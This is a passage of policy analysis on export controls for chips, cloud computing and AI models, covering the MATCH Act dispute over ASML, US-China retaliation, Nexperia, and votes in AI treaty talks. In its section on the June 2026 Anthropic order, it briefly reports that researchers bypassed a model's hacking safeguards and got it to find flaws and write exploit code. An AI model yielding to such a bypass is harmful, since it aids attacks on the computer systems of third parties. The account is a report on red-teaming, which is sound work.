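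ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15%, according to the same IO+ article. Servicing in China accounted for only about 4% of ASML's revenue in 2025, so his figure must also include lost machine sales. Dassen has also argued that the bill would speed up Chinese competitors' development. He has a commercial reason to say so, but Chinese suppliers' share of their home market for chipmaking tools has already grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate quoted by Hindustan Times.

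### The Dutch campaign and the defence bill

The Dutch government told parliament in May 2026 that it had raised its objections, especially to the bill's extraterritorial reach, with both Congress and the administration. *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) reported that cabinet members went to Washington in June for the second time in a short period. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress, according to *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026).

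The bill nevertheless gained ground in November. On the 12th, the chairmen of three House committees urged Congress to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for decades. A scandal over Nvidia's export compliance and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also improved the bill's prospects. The Dutch could do little about either.

Dutch objections became more public that month. The foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. A week later, foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that the government was focused on keeping the act from passing.

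On 30 November the Dutch took the dispute to a meeting of EU trade ministers. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported them, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, that cites POLITICO. Germany also has a commercial stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed.

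US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer joined by video and agreed to keep talking, but stressed that the bill came from Congress, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker*. Sjoerdsma appealed to the administration, saying that Europe did not want the act implemented and that this was "a choice that the administration can make", according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. By then, the Dutch were asking Washington not to enforce the act while still trying to stop it.

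That request may be difficult to grant. Under the House text, the agencies "shall" issue the regulations if an ally has not complied. The administration would still have some discretion in judging whether allied controls have the same effect and in deciding how strictly to enforce its own.

People's Daily Online, also a Chinese state media outlet, reports in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December. The next day Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put the bill in the defence package, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed the package, so the MATCH Act was not law. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks President Trump would have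 to sign almost anything in the package because he wants the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

Eastland reports that, after a change in the final negotiations, ASML and other toolmakers would need an American licence to service restricted machines but would no longer face an outright ban. No one has shown that Dutch lobbying caused the change. If the provision survives, its effect on Chinese factories will depend largely on how many licences the administration grants.

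### What the European Union could do

French trade minister Nicolas Forissier said that the EU would "have a response" if the act harmed companies such as ASML, but did not say what that response would be. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2022), national governments decide on individual export licences within a legal framework agreed at EU level. The EU therefore could not license ASML's exports itself, but it has other legal tools.

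The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with foreign laws listed in its annex, unless the European Commission authorises them to. It also bars European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws. The annex covers US measures on Cuba and Iran. The Commission would have to add the MATCH Act to the annex before the statute could apply to it, and the European Parliament or the member states could object to the addition.

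The experience with Iran suggests that the EU blocking statute would not protect ASML much. The Commission added the reimposed American sanctions to the statute's annex in 2018, but many large European companies left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing access to the United States. ASML depends on the United States even more heavily. If it faced both an American ban and a European prohibition on obeying that ban, the statute would add to the company's difficulties without replacing its American components.

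Chinese law could put the company in a similar position. According to IO+'s October article, China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

A trade response might be more useful to the Dutch than the Blocking Statute. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows measures such as tariffs against a country that uses economic pressure to change a member state's policy. Its main decisions need a qualified majority rather than unanimity. Using it would spread the economic losses from the dispute across the EU. That could help the Netherlands withstand escalation, but governments with no stake in ASML would have to accept some of the losses.

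### Blocking or bargaining over terms

The Dutch campaign looks like an attempt to block the restriction. Berendsen wanted the act not to pass, and ministers reject its extraterritorial reach in principle. The Dutch gathered allies before the law was in force, when opposition should in theory have the best chance. If the bill fails, or the administration declines to apply it after meeting European opposition, the Netherlands could reasonably claim to have blocked it.

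But the Dutch accept some controls on China. They already license many of the machines and, according to IO+, would rather judge exports case by case than accept a blanket ban. Jetten planned to raise the act with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to amuse on X. Trump may want to apply the act loosely to leave himself room to make deals with China. The Dutch could then offer a somewhat stricter national policy in return for keeping control of licences and some servicing, much as they recovered authority over two machines in 2024.

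The evidence so far suggests that they are bargaining, even though they would prefer to stop the bill. In their reported statements, they object and appeal to sovereignty but do not threaten to withhold EUV machines from American customers or their suppliers. This fits the interview finding that American officials did not expect such a threat. The bill's progress also suggests that allied objections carry limited weight in Congress. Domestic companies can sometimes get restrictions removed, though foreign governments apparently cannot. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a different chip restriction removed from the defence bill.

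The MATCH Act could make bargaining harder for the Dutch than it was under Biden. Former officials said they held back mainly to preserve alliances, whereas the House text would require the administration to act after a deadline. ChinaTalk suggests this would also let the president blame Congress when another government complained. The bill would therefore make the American threat more credible but leave negotiators with fewer concessions to offer in return for voluntary cooperation.

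If Trump signed the act in late December 2026, the 150 days would end in late May 2027, and a full extension would last until late August. If the Netherlands adopted equivalent controls in that time, this would suggest that it had been negotiating over terms. The clearest sign of an attempt to block would be if it let ASML sell or service a restricted machine after Washington had refused permission. ASML would then have to decide whether Dutch support was worth the risk of losing American parts.

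## Cases of retaliation and relaxation: when chip, cloud and model restrictions were withdrawn

Since 2025 governments have suspended or loosened several restrictions on chips, data centres and AI models. They may have done so because of pressure from another country, lobbying by companies at home, or a change of mind about a restriction's value. The details of a withdrawal help distinguish these explanations. A government that gives way to foreign pressure usually does so soon after the pressure starts, gets something in return, and keeps the option of reinstating the rule. A government that has changed its mind has less reason to keep that option and should be able to explain what it learned.

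### China's rare-earth rules and the US Affiliates Rule

The US Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive goods covered by American export rules. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended these restrictions, with its Affiliates Rule, to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed organisations, so that a listed company could not buy through a subsidiary. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule adds stakes together, so if two listed companies own 30% and 20% of a third, the third is covered too.

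Ten days later China announced much broader controls on rare earths. From December, some goods made abroad would have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would have examined applications case by case when the materials were for advanced chips or AI research with possible military uses. President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff in response. On 30 October he and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and the United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026).

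The suspensions were due to end in November 2026, but the two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027. The Affiliates Rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). It is less clear whether China has extended its rare-earth suspension. The two notices it issued on 9 November extend the suspension of measures against 16 and 11 named American organisations, according to Libnanews' *China–United States* (2026), and neither deals with rare earths. American lawyers nevertheless describe the rare-earth suspension as China's side of the extended truce.

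Foreign leverage explains the American suspension better than the alternatives. If American exporters' complaints about having to investigate who owned their customers had been decisive, BIS would probably have narrowed the rule. Instead, it left the text unchanged, set aside the public comments it had received, and gave no sign of thinking the rule was a mistake. China's licensing was also easy to reverse, which in theory makes a threat more credible.

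China won only a limited concession. BIS suspended the six-week-old Affiliates Rule but kept its older controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools. China likewise gave up only its October expansion of rare earth controls and kept the licensing of seven rare earths that it had introduced in April 2025. The October rules were so detailed that Chinese officials had probably been preparing them before the Affiliates Rule appeared.

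Beijing may also have gained a pause in new Entity List additions, which neither side announced. By July 2026 BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a CSIS count quoted by S&P Global (2026). The gap began in the month of the Busan meeting, so protecting the truce is a plausible reason. But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", so he may have wanted few new listings anyway.

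### Nexperia

China used a similar method against the Netherlands that October. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and electronics, since 2019. The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. Jacobs's *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* reports that American officials later warned the Dutch of further escalation unless Nexperia removed its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. On 30 September 2025, a day after the Affiliates Rule brought Nexperia under American restrictions, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, took final authority over the company's decisions. An Amsterdam court then suspended Zhang and took control of the company away from Wingtech.

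On 4 October China stopped exports of Nexperia's finished chips. The company's plant in Dongguan, China, had handled about 70% of its shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz warned of disruption, and Nissan cut production at two factories. China eased the ban in early November, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order, calling the suspension a gesture of goodwill.

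Chinese leverage was probably the main reason Karremans gave way, since without the export ban there would have been no shortage to end. The shortages put the Dutch under pressure, and so did European governments with large car industries. But other changes also made it easier for him to give way. He had said he was acting to protect the supply of chips, so he had less need of the order once China let shipments resume, and the court's measures still kept Wingtech out. The United States had also suspended the Affiliates Rule nine days before his decision, which removed an immediate threat to Nexperia's business.

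Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia. Karremans could suspend his own order but not the court's, which limited what Beijing could obtain by pressing the Dutch government. In July 2026 China's commerce ministry said that both governments would create favourable conditions for the companies to settle the dispute through talks, according to Wang's *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss* (2026). They have not settled. Wingtech sued in Dongguan under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, and the court froze 2.1 billion yuan (about $300 million) of assets, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026). In November the Amsterdam court placed new restrictions on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia and its managers, as Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh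 Curbs* (2026) reported.

Meanwhile, each half of Nexperia has become less dependent on the other. The Chinese half found other sources of wafers and restarted the Dongguan plant. The Dutch half has been expanding in Malaysia and the Philippines, and Wingtech's chairwoman said its aim was to have 90% of capacity outside China by mid-2026, according to The Business Times' *Europe and China's feud over chips is reaching a breaking point*. A second export ban would therefore probably hurt European carmakers less than the first did. But factories for such simple chips are far easier to replace than EUV machines, so a supplier of AI inputs could repeat a threat for longer.

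### What American sellers and foreign buyers obtained

The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule a week before leaving office and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. Nvidia attacked the rule publicly. Microsoft asked the new administration to lift the caps on chip exports to countries such as Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. The European Commission complained that the rule treated EU members unequally, since only ten of the 27 were among the 18 countries with nearly unrestricted access.

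Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. This explanation included the complaints of both sellers and buyers. The president had also changed, so nobody in office had to defend the policy.

Supplier states' leverage probably had little to do with the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany were all in the most favoured group, so the states that controlled chokepoints had the least reason to object. The countries facing caps could offer money and markets but had little to withhold. BIS also didn't relax its policy towards China. At the same time, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its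 AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

Its policy on selling to China changed soon afterwards. In April 2025 the administration had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a processor designed to stay within earlier limits, by requiring a licence. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the administration said it would grant licences. Nvidia and its competitor AMD then agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December Trump also allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, in return for 25% of the revenue. The government collects that share as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China.

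All three explanations have some support here. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the H20 had been part of a deal to obtain Chinese rare-earth magnets, which points to foreign leverage. He also argued that Chinese developers should keep using American technology, though not the best of it. Nvidia made a similar argument, so a change of view is hard to distinguish from successful lobbying. The payments came later and gave the Treasury an interest in the sales, but they are too small relative to the federal budget to explain the decision alone.

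| Party | Wanted | Received | Gave in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | End of the AI Diffusion Rule; sales to China | Both, with licences for the H20 and H200 but not its newest chips | 15%, later 25%, of revenue from the China sales |
| EU members outside the top group | Equal access to chips | End of the caps | Nothing specific at the time |
| United Arab Emirates | Chips for a very large data-centre campus | Up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or the equivalent for the state-backed company G42 | Investment in American data centres; security and reporting rules |
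| Saudi Arabia | Chips for its new AI company, Humain | The same quantity as G42 | Investment pledges; security and reporting rules |

The United States approved the Gulf sales in November 2025, six months after Trump visited the region and announced the Abu Dhabi campus. G42's first approval covered roughly a third of the 100,000 or so advanced chips a year it would have received under a draft described in press reports in May. American companies building in the Emirates received separate licences. The Gulf governments controlled no chokepoint in the supply chain, but they offered capital that American developers wanted, and the administration argued that Huawei would supply them if Nvidia did not. The conditions on the sales tied the Gulf states more closely to the United States, which may make them less likely to host training that Washington opposes.

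The United Arab Emirates kept a special arrangement under the November 2026 chip rule. Advanced chips exported there need a licence unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Chip exports to most Middle Eastern countries already needed licences, so the exception may matter more than the requirement.

The administration also approved shipments of nearly 900,000 AI chips from Nvidia and AMD to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee data reported in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Approved chips may not be delivered, however. In 2025, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed its sale, and few were sold. A buyer's government can therefore limit the trade even after the seller's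 government relaxes its restrictions.

### Renting chips abroad

The AI Diffusion Rule was partly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they could not buy. In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a ChinaTalk podcast recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, was a leading customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He also said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

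BIS replaced the rule's limits with a warning to suppliers that it was a "red flag" if a data centre would train models for Chinese companies, because the work might have military uses. Companies in Singapore and Malaysia could still buy advanced chips without a licence, and capacity grew for another 18 months.

The US government tightened the rules in November 2026, after a domestic scandal. Investigators had spent over two years examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, diverted chips to China. Huang resigned and was soon reinstated. According to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, and Senator Maria Cantwell asked why Commerce had not acted on a classified warning in May. BIS issued its remote-access rule on 16 November and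 blacklisted Megaspeed the following week.

The new rule still made concessions to sellers. The Vanguard USA reports that data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, and that the licensing requirement does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The exemption for American companies in the five newly restricted countries requires only monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

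China's leverage did not prevent the rule, even though BIS adopted it during the truce and in the same month as the Shenzhen summit. Trump had defended Lutnick's handling of Megaspeed partly by citing good relations with China, so concern about Beijing may have delayed action. Once the delay became a scandal, domestic pressure seems to have outweighed that concern.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

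On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, which was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version, in the United States or abroad, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

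Lutnick signed the order, an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs an export licence. Kessler later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through a review by several departments and did not need one. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a law on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The law firm called the legal claim novel. BIS had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access.

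The letter said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter gave no details of the evidence. Anthropic says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Kessler would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

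The government withdrew the order in two steps. On 26 June it let a set of American organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic was still arranging access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

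Allied governments had tried to change the decision. Britain asked for an exemption, but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that a source had told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The EU also approached Washington. It had lost access to Mythos only days after Anthropic offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). American organisations regained Mythos 5 first and foreign partners had to wait, which is hard to explain if allied pressure drove the decision to restore access. There is also no public sign that the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea tied their supplies of tools or memory to model access.

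The government said the risk had fallen, and Lutnick based the withdrawal on an assessment of the risks "now presented" by the models. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. But the company also said that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and that government researchers who tested both the old and new safeguards considered them extremely strong. If that is right, the new filter removed little danger, and the government may have learned that its first assessment overstated the risk. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its own tests.

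Domestic pressure was also growing. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*. Members of Congress asked Commerce for its legal basis, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

A bargain between the government and Anthropic probably best explains the timing. The company promised to report malicious activity to the government and to work with it on standards for releasing future models. It also offered officials dedicated staff and computing power, and earlier access for testing. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Kessler told Congress that other companies now knew BIS had such tools. OpenAI had already agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6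 at the government's request.

The order restricted use but not training, so it offers little evidence about whether governments could agree to stop development. It does show that the United States can cut off its allies' access to a leading model overnight and that they can do little to reverse the decision. Repeating such an order could weaken that power. Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands responded by calling for more control over access to frontier models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, and French leaders wanted faster support for Mistral.

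### What did not move

China has still not received an EUV machine, despite the mineral controls and the trade truce. Trump's decision on the H200 excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, and the 2022 American controls on advanced chipmaking tools remain in place.

The argument for selling the H200 to China does not apply to EUV lithography machines. Nvidia could argue that if it did not sell to Chinese developers, they would buy from Huawei and help it improve. China has no EUV manufacturer that would gain customers from a ban, and a machine, once delivered, could produce chips for decades. The Dutch and American governments can each stop a sale, so China would have to persuade both.

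Controls imposed by a single state are imperfect evidence about agreements among many, partly because one government can withdraw its own controls alone. Trump could suspend the Affiliates Rule in exchange for rare earths without any other government's consent. If five governments had adopted the rule together, China would have had to offer something to each, or frighten enough of them into withdrawing that the remaining restrictions would be ineffective. But a state can also aim its retaliation at a group's most vulnerable member, as carmakers' dependence on Nexperia suggests, so adding members does not always make a restriction harder to overturn.

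Governments may also adopt national rules partly to trade them away, and they will withdraw such rules more often than they leave a treaty that took years to negotiate. Quarrels between departments, a change of president and a scandal at one company also affect the American record. Such events could also affect a multilateral agreement, but other members could object if one tried to leave.

The risk of retaliation also depends on the restriction's purpose. China retaliated against rules meant to hold back Chinese companies while American ones carried on. It would have much less reason to withhold minerals over a training limit that it had accepted and that bound its rivals equally. Nvidia, however, would have more reason to object to such a limit than to the rules on China, because it would lose sales everywhere.

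## Votes and signatures in AI talks: who has refused and why

Most of the restrictions that governments withdrew after 2025 were national rules, which a single government could suspend. The record of multilateral talks covers many more states, because governments have to vote, sign or object in front of others. Most of that record concerns weapons and general principles. Only the talks over the European Union's AI Act led to binding duties for developers of large models.

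### Autonomous weapons: the text sought and the text agreed

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under it since 2014. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Supporters of a treaty then hoped the convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, would give them a mandate to negotiate one.

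Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for 25 days of negotiations on AI weapons and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, suggested a draft by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The United States wanted negotiations to last five years (Head Topics, *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*).

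Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. Løvold followed the drafting closely, but he is not neutral because he works for Lex International, which supports a treaty.

| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate | A protocol |
| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
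| Friday night | Negotiate | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument including prohibitions and restrictions, with its legal force undecided |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument, with no mention of prohibitions and its legal force undecided |

Treaty supporters gave up the commitment to a binding protocol during the night, hoping to satisfy both Russia and the United States. Løvold names only Russia as refusing the 2:00 text, so Russia's refusal secured the last two changes, which replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the prohibitions. By then the United States had probably obtained most of what it wanted.

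According to Antena 3's Romanian report *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats told The Guardian that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, while American delegates looked for a statement everyone could accept. The United States could be constructive with little risk while Russia was objecting, so its behaviour does not show that it would have accepted a stronger text.

Russia began obstructing the talks before delegates discussed weapons. On the Monday it objected to observers taking part, including the European Union, which forced delegates to meet informally. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU*, had predicted this a day earlier. Russia accused the EU of politicising the talks and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, according to The Insider (2026), a Russian news outlet. In the corridors, its chief delegate reportedly said he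 had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind, so other delegations had little to offer him even if they could answer the legal argument.

Under the agreed mandate, an expert group has two years to develop the instrument and will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews. That decision would also require consensus, so Russia and the United States can each refuse again in 2028.

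Other states had reservations too. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement. The same article says European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, supported a new protocol or were open to one. Head Topics says France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions. These accounts may be compatible, because a government can prefer a voluntary text and still accept a treaty. Because Russia objected, none of the six had to say what it would do as the only objector.

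Treaty supporters have ways around the consensus rule. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, pointed out that Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of the parties, currently 65, require a conference on a new protocol. However, the article does not clearly allow that conference to adopt a protocol by vote, so an objector might still block it there. Supporters could also write a treaty outside the convention, as supporters of a landmine ban did.

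### Votes in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so governments that dislike a resolution have to vote against it, abstain or stay away. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on drafts before the full Assembly does. The table uses the full Assembly's vote for the first two years and the committee's for the last two.

| Resolution on autonomous weapons | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
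|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024, Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| November 2025, committee | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| October 2026, committee | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Human Rights Watch reported the first vote (2024) and the second. The 2025 figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Small changes in the totals mean little. In 2023 the same resolution won 164 votes in committee and 152 in the full Assembly less than two months later. The drop probably had more to do with attendance than with states changing their minds.

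In October 2026 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Løvold. None of the six governments that reportedly preferred a non-binding agreement the next month voted against it. The resolution called for "an instrument" without specifying a treaty, so a government could support it and still oppose binding rules. Løvold elsewhere counts 130 countries that have signalled support for a treaty, fewer than the 163 that voted for the resolution.

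The United States voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, but that resolution called for much less than the 2026 one, so the American vote could have changed because of the text. The resolutions on military AI provide a better comparison. The United States supported one in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The US delegation said the new resolution risked leading to a global governance regime. The American share of chip design, cloud capacity and frontier models had not changed enough in a year to explain the reversal, but a new administration had taken office.

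The same administration has opposed UN work on civilian AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a 40-member scientific panel to assess the technology's risks and opportunities. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, while China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour. The panel can publish findings but has no power to restrict AI development.

Developing countries have had a different reason for caution. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation worked on the Global Digital Compact, a set of principles that UN members adopted in 2024. She told Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, that some developing countries suspected that talk of safety was a way to deny them access to AI, and compared it to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. She thinks agreement on the need to discuss safety has since grown. The suspicion could return if a limit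 on training froze the current distribution of computing capacity.

### Summit declarations

Summit declarations have no voting rule, so the governments that sign can publish the text without those that don't. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States and China both signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

In February 2025, about 60 countries signed the Paris summit's declaration calling for inclusive and sustainable AI. The signatories included China, India, Japan, South Korea, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, so nearly every important supplier state signed. The United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

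The summits on military AI have lost support as their texts have become more specific. About 60 states endorsed the outcome of each of the first two, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a pledge of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command, according to Asia Financial. The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. Asia Financial reports that China did not endorse the first two texts either, although press coverage in 2023 listed it among the supporters of the Hague text.

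Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research said that fewer countries signed because some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Other attendees said that tension between the United States and Europe had made countries hesitant to sign any joint agreements. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, whose country did sign, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but not ones that put them at a disadvantage against their adversaries.

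Later that month the United States, China and more than 80 other countries signed the declaration of the Delhi summit, which relied on voluntary initiatives. During the summit, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The administration evidently saw no conflict between that position and signing. Its different responses to the Spanish pledge and the Delhi declaration, weeks apart, suggest that it objects to specific expectations more than to signing itself.

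### Europe's 2023 dispute over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act negotiations are better evidence about a limit on developers, because the governments were writing law. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for all developers of foundation models, the large models that companies build other products on. By October negotiators were moving towards a tiered system, with stricter duties for the most powerful models.

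France, Germany and Italy objected in November to binding rules on the models themselves. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Developers would publish basic information about each model, and the law would regulate particular uses of AI. The three governments argued that the risks came from how people used a model and that rules on the technology would hold back European companies.

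France had Mistral AI to protect, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Both companies were trying to compete with American developers, and both lobbied against strict rules. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Italy had no comparable company, so protecting a national developer is a weaker explanation for its position.

The three governments together represented about 47% of the EU's population, well over the 35% that a blocking minority in the Council needs. But such a minority must also include at least four states. The table applies this rule to several possible groups, using 2023 populations.

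| Group voting against | States | Share of EU population | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 3 | 47% | No |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 4 | 47% | Yes |
| Germany, Netherlands | 2 | 23% | No |
| Germany, Netherlands, Italy, Malta | 4 | 36% | Yes |

France, Germany and Italy therefore needed only one more state, of any size, to block a measure. Germany and the Netherlands, the EU's main suppliers of chipmaking equipment, would need at least two more, including a large one such as Italy or France.

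The three governments still had considerable influence. The Council and Parliament both had to approve the law, and Parliament would not accept self-regulation alone. European elections were due in June 2024, so a long dispute could have left the law to a new Parliament. The Council's negotiators also had a practical reason to avoid outvoting three of the EU's four largest economies on an industrial question.

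Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document them, publish a summary of the training data and follow EU copyright law. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" would also have to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes such risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, a level that very few models, including GPT-4, exceeded at the time. Companies that break the rules can be fined.

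France, Germany and Italy failed to remove the binding duties, but they won some concessions. Developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Those who openly publish a model's weights have fewer duties unless the model poses systemic risk, which suited Mistral because it had released its first models that way. The tiered structure predates the three governments' objection, so it is harder to count as a concession.

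France kept asking for changes after the deal on the EU AI Act. President Macron complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced. Germany announced its support at the end of January 2024, which left France without its largest partner and with no prospect of a blocking minority. On 2 February, all 27 governments, including France's, approved the text.

Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of Parliament complained that the French government had defended the company as an independent European alternative to American developers. The government may not have known about the deal, and Mistral remained a French company. Still, the episode shows how hard it is to distinguish a policy of technological independence from support for one firm.

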